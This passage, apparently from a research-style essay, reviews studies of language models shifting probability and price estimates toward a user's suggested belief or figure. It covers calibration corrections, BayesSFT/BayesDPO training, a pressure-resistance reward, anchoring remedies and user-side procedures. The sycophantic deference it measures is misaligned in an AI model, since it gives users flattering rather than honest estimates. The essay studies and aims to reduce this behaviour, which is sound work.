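In the earlier bargaining example, the model's prior is 40%, its own numbers imply a posterior of 57%, and its stated posterior is 75% once the prompt includes the user's belief. Suppose that deals the model rates at 40% happen 10% of the time. Correcting the prior to 10% divides its odds by six, from 2/3 to 1/9, so the second step also divides the odds of the stated posterior by six.

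| Correction | Implied posterior | Stated posterior | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 75% | 18 points |
| Prior only | 18% | 75% | 57 points |
| Prior and posterior | 18% | 33% | 15 points |

In Atwell and colleagues' data, averaged over the untrained models, correcting only the priors raised the Bayesian error, and correcting both the priors and the answers lowered it significantly, whether or not the prompt contained the user's belief. Correcting the priors alone increases the error because it moves the standard the model's answer is measured against but leaves the answer where it was. The priors themselves became much more accurate. With direct questions, their Brier score improved from 0.296 to 0.158.

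But the method can't remove the user effect. It multiplies the odds of every posterior for a question by the same factor, so the ratio between the odds of any two posteriors stays the same. In the table, the stated odds are 2.25 times the implied odds both before the correction and after the full one. The gap narrows from 18 to 15 points only because the same ratio covers fewer percentage points near the end of the scale. In the paper's results for direct questions, the correction changed the user effect by at most 0.012 in any of the six models and left Claude Haiku 4.5's at 0.069.

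The same would happen with a price. If GPT's neutral prices turned out to be 10% too low, a correction would multiply each price by 1.1. That would raise the neutral average to $62.67 and the average after the $90 suggestion to $82.20. The correction would fix the error in the neutral prices, but the shift toward the suggestion would grow from $17.76 to $19.54.

### Training on coherent answers

Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B in two ways that required no true outcomes. For BayesSFT, they selected the 200 neutral posteriors in each of three datasets that agreed best with the model's other answers. They then trained the model to give the same posterior whether the prompt was neutral or reported the belief of a third party or the user. For BayesDPO, they used pairs of candidate posteriors and rewarded the one closer to the model's Bayesian answer. Both methods lowered the Bayesian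 error significantly, but their effect on the shifts was less clear. The table gives the shifts in log-odds.

| Model and way of asking | From a third party's belief | User effect | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one direct answer | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |
| BayesSFT, one direct answer | 0.657 | 0.120 | 0.776 |
| BayesDPO, one direct answer | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.696 |
| Untrained, five sampled answers | 0.170 | 0.350 | 0.505 |
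| BayesSFT, five sampled answers | 0.564 | 0.217 | 0.774 |
| BayesDPO, five sampled answers | 0.178 | 0.161 | 0.344 |

BayesSFT nearly eliminated the user effect for direct answers, but the model started to follow third parties instead. With five sampled answers, its total shift was larger than before training. A neutral estimate of 50% would have become 62% in the untrained model and 68% after BayesSFT. BayesSFT would have looked successful if only the user effect had been measured. BayesDPO reduced the total shift for both direct and sampled answers, so it is more promising, though the evidence comes from one very small model.

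### Separating pressure from evidence

A model could also resist pressure by ignoring everything in the prompt, including good evidence. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, designed a training reward to prevent this. For each question, they wrote two passages of evidence that supported opposite positions, and combined each with three levels of pressure, such as a claim of expertise. The pressure always favoured the same position, so in half of the cases it contradicted the evidence. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward had five parts:

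| Part | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | rewards staying close to the model's neutral answer to the same evidence |
| Context fidelity | rewards an answer that expresses the same position as that neutral answer |
| Position consistency | rewards taking the other side when the evidence supports the other side |
| Agreement suppression | penalizes vague answers and answers that repeat the user's opinion |
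| Factual correctness | rewards the right answer, in mathematics and physics only |

The outcomes were positions expressed in text and right or wrong answers, so this evidence concerns categorical responses. Averaged over seven models, the share of answers that kept their position under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on matters of opinion. A separate benchmark, which left more room for improvement, uses prompts that mention a wrong answer before the model replies. The training didn't include this form of pressure, yet the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested, for example from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. All five still gave in more than half the time.

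Before using the reward, Mohsin and colleagues trained the models only on answers to prompts without pressure. After this stage, the share of factual questions on which Llama-3.1-8B kept its position under the strongest pressure fell from 95.3% to 80.9%, so training on neutral prompts alone made this model easier to sway. The full training then raised the share to 97.1%. I would treat the exact size of the drop with caution, because the paper reports another measure for the same stage as −0.78 but defines it as an average of probabilities, which cannot be negative.

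To adapt the reward to prices, researchers could vary the production cost in a brief as the evidence and a manager's suggestion as the pressure, then reward prices that respond to the cost and stay near the neutral estimate for that cost. However, this would penalise every movement towards a suggestion. That is appropriate when the suggestion is merely repeated, but a model should give some weight to an estimate from a surveyor who has been inside the house.

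### Remedies for anchored quantities

The most direct evidence on quantities comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested remedies on two small models. The anchors were comparison questions and unrelated statements, so the tests involved little social pressure. The table gives the average anchoring index on comparison questions, and then the share of unrelated-statement questions that counted as anchored.

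| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394; 29.0% | 0.463; 35.0% |
| Request to think carefully | 0.368; 34.3% | 0.470; 37.5% |
| Helpful background knowledge | 0.410; 62.2% | 0.418; 42.5% |
| A second turn to improve the answer | 0.368; 41.0% | 0.557; 37.5% |
| Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations | 0.394; 25.0% | 0.464; 27.5% |
| Contrasting the last layer with a higher earlier layer | 0.377; 38.9% | 0.393; 35.0% |
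| Setting a standard first, then answering | 0.305; 33.3% | 0.344; 50.0% |

No remedy improved both measures in both models. The last remedy, which has the model write down the standard it will use before answering, reduced the index most. In Llama, it also cut the share of comparison questions that counted as anchored from 38.3% to 19.0%. But it raised the share of anchored unrelated-statement questions in both models. Fine-tuning reduced anchoring on unrelated statements but did not change the index. There were only 40 unrelated-statement questions, so a change of five percentage points is two questions, and the smaller differences mean little.

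Asking Qwen to reconsider was one of the worst options, as its index rose from 0.463 to 0.557. The anchor was still in the conversation when it answered again. The same problem may explain why GPT-4.1's scores dropped further when it analysed each grading criterion with an earlier score in view.

### Warning a forecaster about anchoring

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions to a plain forecasting prompt, including a warning against anchoring. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave probabilities for 100 yes/no questions. The warning raised the Brier score by 0.001, which means slightly lower accuracy, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

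However, the prompts contained no suggested number, so the test measured a warning's side effects and not whether it helps a model resist an anchor. The side effects were small. Forecasts with the warning were on average 11.9 points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 points for the plain prompt, and no other prompt brought them closer. A model that moves towards 50% after every warning would seem to resist a high suggestion without being any better at weighing it.

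Telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way made their forecasts significantly worse, by 0.030, and produced the most extreme forecasts, an average of 19.9 points away from 50%. This is a reason for caution about BayesSFT and BayesDPO, which train a model to be consistent with its own numbers. Training differs from instruction, but in both cases coherence doesn't help if the numbers going into Bayes' rule are poor.

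### From categories to quantities

Temperature scaling has had one partial test on quantities. When Epstein and colleagues built intervals from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities for FermiEval, they chose the temperature that gave the best average interval score on half of the questions and applied it to the other half. The table compares Winkler scores, where lower is better.

| Target coverage | Model's own intervals | Token probabilities with temperature scaling | Conformal adjustment |
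|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.92 | 33.32 | 20.78 |
| 95% | 55.58 | 52.70 | 42.68 |
| 99% | 237.57 | 191.03 | 108.98 |

In tests that used only neutral prompts, the categorical method helped at the two higher targets and did harm at 90%. Conformal adjustment, which works with distances between numbers, was better every time. So a method for categories can work on a quantity that has been turned into a short list, but it loses some of the benefit.

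Hu and Su's experiment applies pressure but does not ask for numeric estimates, which FermiEval collects without pressure. A combined test would fit each correction method on neutral prompts, then apply it unchanged to prompts that suggest values above or below the neutral estimate. QuantSightBench's questions would suit this test because their answers are known and the models it evaluates already give intervals. The results should show coverage separately for high and low suggestions. If a model tends to guess too low, high suggestions could improve coverage by accident, and a combined figure could hide the damage from low ones.

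### Three simple procedures

Keeping suggested figures away from the model avoids much of the distortion. For example, a user can ask for an estimate before mentioning any figure, save it, and end the conversation. Ending there is safer because a challenge after the first answer moved Claude's price estimates much further than an early suggestion did, although it moved GPT's less.

If a user can't remove the number, for example because it runs through a long document, they can run the prompt once with a high suggestion and once with a low one. The gap between the answers shows how sensitive the estimate is, and their midpoint may cancel some of the pull. For Claude, suggestions of $52 and $78 gave average prices of $58.33 and $70.12, with a midpoint of $64.23, about 50 cents from the neutral estimate. For GPT, suggestions of $47 and $70 gave $52.46 and $68.39. The midpoint was $60.43, about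 $3.50 above the neutral estimate, because the upward pull was stronger than the downward pull. When a neutral prompt is possible, it gives a better central estimate and needs one run instead of two.

Neither procedure uses the information in the suggestion. A fixed formula does:

final estimate = (1 − w) × neutral estimate + w × outside figure

The weight w should come from the source's track record. If a consultant's past figures justify a weight of 0.2, GPT's neutral $56.97 and the consultant's $90 combine to $63.58. GPT's own adjusted estimate was $74.73, which corresponds to a weight of 0.54 on the $90. A formula can also correct for too little weight, such as the low weight Gemini 3.8 Flash gave to market prices.

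The formula also makes conformal prediction usable again, because the model receives only neutral prompts and its part of the estimate therefore resembles the past cases. The combined estimate needs its own margin, which a company can calculate by applying the same formula to earlier products and their outside figures. This method still assumes that the new figures come from similar sources. It could also fail if people tend to offer suggestions for unusual products, where the model's neutral estimates are less accurate.

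There may be no record from which to calculate w for a single new T-shirt, so someone will have to choose its value. That choice could be wrong, but it is visible, and it stays the same even if the manager keeps mentioning the price.
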